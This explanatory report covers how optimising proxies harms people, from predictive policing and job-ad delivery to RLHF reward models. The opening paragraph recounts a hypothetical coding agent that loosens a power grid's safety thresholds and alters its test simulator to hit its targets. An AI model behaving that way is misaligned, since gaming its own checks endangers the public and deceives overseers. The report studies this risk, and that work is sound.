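Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In their example, a highly capable coding agent manages software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It also alters the simulator. These changes put the public at risk of a major blackout. An untrained agent taking random actions would be unlikely to do much damage.

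Their theorem assumes that the designers fix the objective in advance and judge only outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment well enough to find the best strategy. It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. The objective must then contain at least this much information about what people want:

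(1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, so it is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. 1/*p* is roughly the number of alternatives needed in case the first outcome cannot be reached.

The result's practical importance depends on numbers nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be impossible to provide. But if the lowest acceptable performance is 0.5 on their scale, pursuing an arbitrary objective would score about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

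They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what people want, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than the best uninformed behaviour. This requires that some of the equally promising uninformed options turn out better than others, so that a little information can help to choose between them. The theorem doesn't identify the right proxy or how much to optimise it.

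### How well the assumptions fit real systems

These theorems apply only partly to software that ranks people. The care programme's software chose from a fixed list of patients and couldn't change their lives to raise its score, so the results about unbounded losses don't apply. The argument behind the first omission theorem still applies, because places were scarce and nothing in the objective protected people whose needs didn't show up as cost. The harm was bounded, but a patient who lost a place could still suffer the maximum.

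Recommendation systems are a closer fit, since they choose from huge numbers of items and can change what their users want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated one with a user whose stated preferences drifted towards whatever the system had shown before. The designers' measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real platforms.

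The evidence on tails is mildly encouraging for language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined scores from two reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. However, the paper's guarantees of good results require errors to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice.

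The assumption of full, continuing optimisation is also doubtful. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a frozen model is safe, because it might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

One remedy is to penalise a system for departing from a policy that people already trust. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the system maximises *λ* × proxy − KL, each option's new probability is proportional to its probability under the trusted policy × *e*^(*λ* × proxy value). A larger *λ* makes the system optimise the proxy harder.

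Suppose the council's baseline gives each hour to either group with equal probability, every hour helps equally, and the software counts the second group's hours at half their value. With *λ* = 1, the second group gets 38% of the hours. With *λ* = 5 it gets 8%, and with *λ* = 20 almost nothing.

However, the formula also preserves the baseline's faults. If past practice gave the second group 5% of the hours, the group will still get 5% after the council corrects the weight to 1. A group that got nothing under past practice will get nothing at any level of optimisation pressure.

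An average penalty can also allow a system to treat a few people very badly. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of help under the baseline. Cutting that chance to zero for 1% of people adds about the same average penalty as cutting it to 44% for everyone. Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result for proxies with heavy-tailed errors. A system can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely doing something that the proxy enormously overrates. The result may be no better for people than the baseline.

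*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that penalising changes in a system's actions can be ineffective, according to Kwa and colleagues. It proposes penalising changes in how often the system ends up in each situation, since one unusual action can lead to a very different situation. Kwa and colleagues say that a KL penalty keeps its weakness even when developers apply it to situations.

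### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimising before the proxy reaches its maximum, or use a smaller model that can't optimise as far. In the hiring example, the best cut-off in the table was 30 points, but only someone who measured ability could know that. If there are no cheats, stopping there also means that the average ability of those selected is 17.5 when it could have been 31.5.

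Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation pressure with a quantiliser, which chooses at random from a top-scoring share of the options. An employer could do the same by holding a lottery among everyone above 30 points. But a lottery helps only people who score high enough to enter it. In the training example, the 500 staff with the most recorded hours were all full-time, so a lottery among them would still have excluded every part-time employee.

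### Setting a floor for each group

A floor is a minimum that the system must give each group, whatever the objective favours. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it raises the lowest value an omitted attribute can take. If the council guarantees each group 30 hours, even software that ignores the second group must divide the hours 70/30. Under diminishing returns, that gives a true total of 13.84, only 2% below the best possible.

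A floor costs something when the software's lower weight was correct. If the second group really benefits half as much, a 30-hour floor reduces the true total by less than 1% under diminishing returns. If every hour helps as much as the last, it reduces the total by 15%, from 100 to 85. The council also has to record who belongs to each group, and a floor for a group doesn't protect everyone in it. The software could give all 30 hours to the members who are easiest to serve. (Worst-group training takes a related approach by concentrating on whichever group a system currently serves worst.)

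### Adding terms to the objective

Designers can add terms for what the objective left out, such as diversity on the content platform. Each term needs its own measure and weight. When benefits don't diminish, a weight that is slightly too low can exclude a group as completely as a weight of zero. Terms can also conflict, and Maier and colleagues warn that blending such objectives makes it harder to guarantee how a system will behave.

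Combining several measures of the same goal also helps, because some of their errors cancel out. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose this as future work. In the hiring example, averaging two tests with independent errors would make two-thirds of any gain real instead of half, and averaging four would make it four-fifths. The employer would have to pay for the extra tests, and averaging would not remove an error that every test shared, such as scoring the same group 5 points too low.

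## Retraining on live data without driving people out of it

The council in the previous section allocated home help using a survey that the software's decisions did not affect. Many organisations instead retrain their systems on data partly shaped by those systems' earlier decisions. In this feedback loop, a small early error can grow until a group almost disappears from the data.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

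*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on the subject and sorts the loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What a decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | People whose accents a speech recogniser handles badly stop using it |
| Individual | What people are really like | A news recommender shifts its readers' opinions |
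| Feature | The recorded information about a person | A borrower repays a loan and her credit score rises |
| Model | Which outcomes developers can train on | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The outcome the system tries to predict | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

One system can have several of these loops, and a lending system can have all five. People may also react strategically, for example by opening extra credit lines to improve their credit record.

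Some feedback loops reduce errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate new information about those users kept arriving, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. Loops that exclude people tend instead to cut off information about the people a system serves worst.

### Sending police where they found crime before

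PredPol, a commercial program, predicts where police will record incidents. It assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, like the aftershocks of an earthquake. Lum and Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) later explained why with a simple mathematical model.

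Suppose an officer patrols one of two districts, North or South, each day. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in North and a black ball for each one in South. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of balls eventually settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the balls the urn started with, so no amount of patrolling will reveal that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, North's long-run share of patrols will usually be between 50% and 70%, and most likely close to 60%.

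If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South, the urn eventually sends her to South every day. If the urn starts with an even mix, South at first receives 11 of every 21 new balls on average. This raises its share of patrols, so it then receives more than 11 of the next 21 on average. Whatever the current mix, South's average share of the new balls is higher than its share of the balls already in the urn.

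But "eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, South will on average get only about 54% of patrols after 10,000 days, or 27 years, compared with its 52% share of crime. With rates this close, the more immediate problem is that the model preserves any imbalance in the initial record.

The urn shifts towards one area faster when the areas differ more and when old records fade sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, so old records faded. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of police to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

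Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because they can enter the record without a patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, no matter how often they see police.

### Correcting for where the police went

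Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover, and a larger share in places they visit more. Suppose North and South both have a 10% crime rate, but North gets 90% of the patrols. Over 1,000 daily patrols, officers will find about 90 crimes in North and ten in South. The police keep each North incident with a probability of 10%, which is South's share of patrols, and each South incident with a probability of 90%, which is North's share. This leaves about nine incidents from each district, in line with their equal crime rates.

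Discarding 82 of 100 records wastes data. The alternative is to keep every record and reweight it, as a bank can with its past loans. Dividing each district's count by its share of patrols gives 90/0.9 = 100 for North and 10/0.1 = 100 for South.

Either method changes only the data that go into the program, so a police force could use it without access to the supplier's code. Ensign and colleagues tested the first method on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. The corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

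The correction adjusts for where officers go but not for what they notice there, so it would still give District A in the earlier example twice the crime rate of District B. The correction also needs every district to get some patrols. PredPol sends officers to the places with the highest predictions, and if it never sends them to a district, there are no discovered incidents there to reweight.

### How a low average error drives people away

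Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how badly it served each person. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can shrink a small group of users.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses a speech recogniser with a single setting from 0 to 10. It works best at 0 for 90 users with one accent and at 10 for ten users with another, and each step away from a user's best setting adds one percentage point to their error rate. Each step up from 0 therefore adds a point of error for 90 people and removes one for ten, so the average error is lowest at 0. At that setting the smaller group has ten extra points of error, whereas a setting of 5 would have given everyone five.

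Groups of equal size aren't safe either. With 50 users in each, every setting gives the same average, but once one person leaves, the best setting jumps to the other group's end of the scale.

To work out what happens when badly served users leave, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use this formula for the size of each group:

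users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

A group stays the same size when departures equal arrivals, so its stable size is the number who arrive each round divided by the share who leave each round. Suppose eight people from the larger group and two from the smaller one arrive each round. If 10% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one leave each round, the groups settle at 8/0.1 = 80 and 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7 people. The smaller group then makes up 7.7% of users, although it makes up 20% of arrivals.

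| Share who leave each round | Larger group settles at | Smaller group settles at | Smaller group's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of both groups | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 10% and 30% | 80 | 6.7 | 7.7% |
| 10%, and a rate that rises as the smaller group shrinks | 80 | 4.5 | 5.3% |
| 20% of both groups | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The third row includes retraining, on the assumption that 30% of the smaller group leave each round when they make up 20% of users, and that this rate rises by one percentage point for every point of share they lose, because the next model learns less about them. By the time the group's share stops falling, 45% of its members are leaving each round.

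The company might not notice. In the second row, ten people arrive and ten leave each round, so the total is steady. The overall departure rate is only 11.5%, even though the rate in the smaller group is 30%. Surveys of current users would mostly reach people satisfied enough to have stayed.

New arrivals keep the smaller group from vanishing in this example, but who arrives may depend on who is already there. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users left a platform if it didn't recommend an item to them, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. The group that was less interested in the item on average fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

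### Fairness rules that don't keep people

Zhang and colleagues asked whether common fairness rules would prevent this. They studied three, which give both groups the same cut-off score, the same selection rate, or the same false positive rate (the share of people who should get a "no" who instead get a "yes"). They proved that under each rule, a group that starts to lose share can keep losing it, because the model increasingly favours the group that supplies more of the data. In simulations with artificial data, one group came to dominate the system, sometimes even when more people arrived from the other group.

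A rule works if it equalises whatever makes people leave. When inaccuracy drives people away, giving both groups the same average loss keeps each group's share of users in line with its share of arrivals. When people leave because of refusals, as loan applicants might, the lender would have to equalise refusals instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right rule depends on knowing why people leave. Organisations often don't know this.

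Equalising service can also make it worse for the larger group. A setting of 5 on the speech recogniser would equalise the errors, but if 20% of each group then left each round, the smaller group would settle at 10 people instead of 6.7, and the larger at 40 instead of 80 (last row of the table). A recogniser that could use a different setting for each accent would be a better remedy.

### Training for the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

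Companies often have no record of their users' accents or ethnic groups. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore adapted a method called distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't need group labels. Developers choose the smallest group they want to protect, such as 10% of users. The method then trains the model to reduce its loss on the mix of users for which it performs worst, within limits that depend on that minimum size. They prove that the loss for this worst mix is at least as high as the average loss of any group above the minimum size, so reducing it lowers the most that any such group can lose on average.

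In practice, the method ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold *η* and concentrates on the rest. It minimises the average of

[max(loss − *η*, 0)]²

With a threshold of 4 in the speech example, the best setting moves from 0 to 4.2, even though nobody has recorded anyone's accent. The larger group then has 4.2 extra points of error and the smaller group has 5.8.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with two groups of equal size, which an ordinary model initially served about equally well. Random fluctuations then made the model less accurate for one group, and in most runs that group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training. The robust method kept the worse-served group's accuracy at about 80%.

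They then tested software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained models on 366,361 tweets, which they had divided into African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers each retype ten tweets with one of the models. The workers rated the software from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated rounds of training.

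For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who said they would stay from 70% to 85%. Results for Standard American English were only slightly worse. In the worked example, cutting departures from 30% to 15% would double the smaller group, from 6.7 people to 13.3. However, nobody in the experiment left or came back. The workers retyped tweets the researchers had assigned and said whether they would keep using the product, and people who say they would don't always do so.

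The method has trouble distinguishing a minority from bad data. Someone who types gibberish to disrupt the software also has a high loss, so the method will give their data more weight in training. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

The method also depends on a sound label. The employer's system in the training example predicted the recorded hours of part-time staff perfectly, so their loss was zero and the method would ignore them.

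### How a job advert misses people nobody excluded

Online advertising can exclude people earlier, before they know that there is anything to apply for. When someone opens a page, the platform holds an automatic auction among the adverts that could fill the space. In a simple version, the winner is the advert with the highest

value = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Real auctions can also take account of other things, such as an advert's quality.

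Suppose a garage offers £1 per click for an advert for a mechanic's job, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the advert to a man is worth 3p, and showing it to a woman is worth 2p. If a rival advert is worth 2.5p for everyone, the auction shows the job to every man and no woman, even though women are predicted to click two-thirds as often as men. If the 2% prediction is too low, the platform won't find out, because no woman sees the advert.

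The same thing can happen when the predictions are equal. Suppose both sexes have a 3% chance of clicking, but a cosmetics company is willing to pay 4p to reach each woman. The garage then loses every auction for women because they are more expensive to reach.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook delivers adverts. They bought adverts for several kinds of job and aimed them all at the same audience. The people who saw the adverts for lumber jobs were 90% male, while those who saw the adverts for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. Delivery could still be skewed when the researchers made the images almost transparent, so that software could detect them but people couldn't. This suggests the platform was predicting interest from the image itself, before people had a chance to react.

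More men than women may be qualified for lumber work, so researchers at the University of Southern California compared adverts for similar jobs at companies with different workforces. According to The Swaddle's *Men, Women See Different Job Listings on Facebook Due to Algorithm Bias*, Facebook was more likely to show a woman a technical job at Netflix, which employs many women, than a job at a maker of graphics chips, which employs fewer. The researchers concluded that differences in qualifications could not justify the gap. Comparing two adverts also helps rule out innocent explanations that would affect both, such as more men being online that day.

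### Two European rulings on Meta

The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests in Europe. In the Netherlands, it bought nine gender-neutral adverts that linked to real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or older, according to NL Times' *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads*. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026 that Facebook showed jobs for mechanics mostly to men and jobs for teachers mostly to women.

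Meta, which owns Facebook, told Global Witness that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. But the tests concerned delivery, which happens after the advertiser has chosen an audience. The ban may even make a skew harder to correct, because an employer who notices that few women are seeing an advert can't pay for a second campaign aimed at women.

Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect gender discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in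 job ads, European human rights body rules*.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor says the company accepted during the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender, among other data. Her organisation had also found that some adverts reached certain age groups more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

In October 2025 the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect discrimination based on sex and recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Meta had three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling. Buying the same adverts again would be the simplest way to check whether delivery has changed.

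In the United States, Facebook had earlier agreed to build a system to address discrimination in how it delivers housing adverts, according to MediaLaws. The system deals with what happens in the auction, which a ban on targeting does not.

### Trying some decisions at random

A system can't correct a mistaken prediction about people it never selects. Exploration means making a small share of decisions at random, or against the system's recommendation, to learn what would happen. The burden varies widely and doesn't always fall on the organisation that benefits from the information.

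Exploration costs little in advertising. Suppose the platform in the mechanic example has 100,000 chances to show women an advert, and uses a random 5,000 of them for the garage's job advert. Each is worth 2p instead of 2.5p, so the platform loses £25. In return, it learns women's click rate on the job advert to within about 0.4 percentage points, and women see the job 5,000 times when they would otherwise have missed it.

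Experimenting with loans is much more expensive. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans to people it would normally refuse, and 30 of them default. If a repaid loan earns £500 and a default costs £5,000, the bank loses £115,000 and still knows the default rate only to within about nine percentage points. Seventy people get a loan they can repay, but the other 30 are left with debts and worse credit scores. The bank could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, although people may repay these more reliably than large ones.

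In policing, much of the burden falls on residents, because a random patrol can lead to stops and searches of people nobody suspected. In bail decisions, someone released at random might commit a crime against a person who had no say in the experiment. In such cases, it may be better to use existing differences between decision makers, such as those between lenient and strict judges, than to create new ones.

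Exploration can also bring at least as much benefit as it gives up. Suppose the employer in the training example holds back 25 of its 250 places and draws lots for them among the 200 part-time staff. About six of the winners would benefit greatly. The 25 full-time staff who lose their places are the lowest-ranked of those selected, and none of them would have benefited greatly. The employer can't know this in advance, but it could start to find out from skills tests after the courses.

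### Records, simulations and alarms

Exploration is of little use without a record of who could have been selected and what their chances were. To reweight the lottery winners' test results, for example, the employer has to know that each part-time employee had a one-in-eight chance. For every decision, an organisation should therefore log everyone who was eligible, their scores, their probability of selection, the version of the system and any later outcome. The police correction requires the same kind of information about patrols.

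An advertising platform should also log the auctions that an advert loses. Without these logs, an auditor can see that few women saw the advert for the mechanic's job, but not whether the cause was a low predicted click rate or a higher bid from a rival. The first would call for better predictions, while the second might require a guaranteed minimum share of views. The logs contain personal data about people who never dealt with the advertiser, so the platform should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

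Before releasing a retrained system, developers can simulate several rounds of decisions, departures and new data. They should try several assumptions about who arrives and why people leave, because these largely determine the result. For example, a group will never disappear in a simulation that gives it a steady flow of arrivals, but it might if newcomers resemble existing users. If a group shrinks under most plausible assumptions, the developers should change the system before release.

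After release, alarms should track each group separately. Suppose a service has 80,000 users in one group and 20,000 in another. Each month, 8,000 people join the larger group, 2,000 join the smaller one, and 10% of each group leaves. A new model then raises the smaller group's monthly departure rate to 30%.

| | Before the change | After one month | After two months | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
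| Total users | 100,000 | 96,000 | 93,200 | 91,240 |
| Smaller group | 20,000 | 16,000 | 13,200 | 11,240 |
| Smaller group's share | 20% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

An alarm triggered when the group's share falls below 15% would take two months to go off. One that compares departure rates would go off in the first month, before most of the damage. The total falls by only 4% in that month and by less each month after, so managers who watch only the total might think the problem was going away.

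Comparing a group's share of current users with its share of new sign-ups also works after the numbers have stopped changing. But it misses people who hear that a service works badly for them and never sign up, so the company also needs outside data, such as a census.

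## Learning the objective from human behaviour and ratings

In the systems described so far, people chose the objective themselves, even when it fitted their goal badly. Designers of video feeds and chatbots usually can't write down what makes a video worth watching or an answer good, so they have the system infer its objective from people's behaviour or ratings. That objective depends on whose data they collect and how they combine data from people who disagree.

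### What clicks and watch time measure

A feed that maximises engagement, such as clicks or watch time, uses what people do as evidence of what they value. But someone who watches videos until two in the morning may love them or be unable to stop, and the viewing record is the same either way. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, explain that preferences and irrationalities together produce behaviour, and that nobody can infer either one from behaviour alone. Designers have to add an assumption, for example that a viewer's considered rating is better evidence of their preferences than a late-night click.

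Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

chance = *e*^(−*P* − *I*)

*P* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *I* is the squared distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on this user. The benefit to the user depends only on *P* and equals 10 − 100*P*, where zero is the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

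Suppose one video has a *P* of 0.05 and an *I* of 0.6. The user would gain five points from it, but has only a 52% chance of finishing it. Another video has a *P* of 0.15 and an *I* of 0.1. The recommender picks this second video, which the user has a 78% chance of finishing, even though the user would be five points better off doing something else.

In a simulation of 150 users, a recommender that had full information about them got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them with an average benefit of about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish 46%, with a benefit of about +3. When a watch-maximising recommender started with information only about users' preferences, its recommendations became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses.

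These figures don't estimate the harm on any real platform. In the model, tricks have exactly as much influence as preferences, and the negative result depends on the value assigned to users' other activities.

### Feeds built from what people ask for

The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so engagement was a worse guide than chance to what they said they wanted.

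*Compass* (2026) reports a field study of a system that lets people tell a video feed what they want to see more of and what to avoid. Compared with another system that also filtered out unwanted videos, Compass showed people significantly more of what they had asked for, and they spent a larger share of their watch time on it. Part of that increase is automatic, because people can only watch what the feed shows them. A larger share doesn't mean more total watch time, which matters more to a platform that sells adverts.

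How designers ask people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. When people specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people don't always state what they really want. They note that Netflix started with customers' ratings of DVDs but found behaviour more useful for its business.

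### How a reward model learns from choices

Chatbot developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers assume that each answer has a score, *r*, and that the chance of someone choosing A over B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of one point gives 73%.
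3. They adjust a reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. They train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. On a scale from 0 to 1, 60 of them value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so they slightly prefer A. The other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. The recorded choices are most probable when the predicted chance of A is also 60%, which gives

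*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The gap would be the same if the 60 had loved A and the 40 had hardly cared, so it doesn't reflect how strong people's preferences were.

A chatbot that maximises only this score always gives answer A. If the penalty is included with weight *w*, a chatbot that starts by giving each answer half the time ends up giving A with odds of *e*^(0.405/*w*) to 1.

| Penalty weight | How often the chatbot gives A |
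|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0 | 100% |

Average satisfaction is 0.36 if everyone gets A and 0.70 if everyone gets B. With a weak penalty, the chatbot almost always gives the 40 an answer that is worthless to them.

### Hidden differences among raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from mostly high-income customers. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford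 college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives. With only two answers this is majority rule, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B to A, so A ranks first. If the 60 rank a new answer, C, last and the 40 rank it between B and A, B's Borda count is 70% and A's is 60%, so B now ranks first.

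| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes top, although 60 raters still prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. Which group's favourite wins can therefore depend on which other options the developers happened to include in the comparisons. The 60 could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

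They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the ratings. When the researchers tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. But a wide range doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so developers would still have to find out that the dissatisfied users were low-income students.

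### How much satisfaction is lost on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction after training

A method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all possible populations of users. In the 60/40 example, always giving A has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

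They assume that people are somewhat inconsistent, and that a number *β* describes how reliably each person picks the answer they value more. With *β* = 5, someone who values one answer a full point above another picks it 99% of the time, but someone who values it only a tenth of a point more picks it 62% of the time. This inconsistency is useful because it gives some information about how much people care. At the same *β*, the 60 raters in the example would often pick B, so A would win only 38% of comparisons and the reward model would favour B. A wins most comparisons only if *β* is above about 16. Whether the example describes a real rating exercise therefore depends on how consistently people choose when they hardly care.

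If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*)

This limit is about 1.1 when *β* is 1, 2.5 when *β* is 5 and 5 when *β* is 10. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. For large *β*, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice the limit. Requiring the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with *β*.

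Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues are more optimistic about RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They found that RLHF is nearly optimal on average when the answers people compare are distributed like the chatbot's own answers before RLHF. They also found that a mismatch causes some unavoidable loss, but that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can act on this by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

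Neither result protects a minority. Suppose that dropping the Pell Grant information raises satisfaction by one point for each of 80 high-income students and lowers it by three points for each of 20 low-income students. The total rises by 20 points, so even a method that measured everyone's satisfaction perfectly would drop the information. Nash learning doesn't help the 40 raters either. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins the vote against B and against any mix of the two, so the chatbot always gives A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies the loss for each participant instead of the average loss.

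### Diverse raters and the biases of reward models

A more diverse panel of raters helps when the panel doesn't represent the users. If 20% of students have low incomes but only 5% of raters do, a representative panel would quadruple low-income raters' share of the vote. They would still lose most votes by 80 to 20, so diversity doesn't solve the problem of how to combine the ratings.

Existing data are often unrepresentative. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that text resembling African American Language was scarce in the public datasets used to train the reward models it examined. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward models' scores for paired texts in standard and African American English. Most of the models scored the two versions differently, but which version scored higher varied by task. Adding a fixed bonus to text in African American English would therefore narrow the gap in scores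 on some tasks and widen it on others.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective wasn't enough to correct this. Overall scores can hide such problems. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models penalised racial and religious stereotypes but rewarded gender and occupational ones, and these tendencies partly cancelled out in the total. The models that penalised stereotypes most strongly even scored irrelevant answers above coherent stereotypical ones.

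### Separate reward models and separate answers

Developers can also train a reward model for each group and then choose the answers that do best for whichever group is worst off. This keeps a small group from being outvoted, but it can have strange results.

| What the chatbot gives | The 60 | The 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A 45% of the time, to help the worst-off group | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
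| A to the 60 and B to the 40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

If everyone gets B, the 60 are worse off than the 40, so the rule mixes in answer A. Each of the 40 then loses about 0.45 points, and each of the 60 gains less than 0.05. The rule also requires information that comparisons don't provide. Adding ten points to every score in a reward model doesn't change its predictions, so developers have to decide how one group's scale compares with another's. Asking people to rate answers from 0 to 1 would provide some of this information, although people may use the same scale differently.

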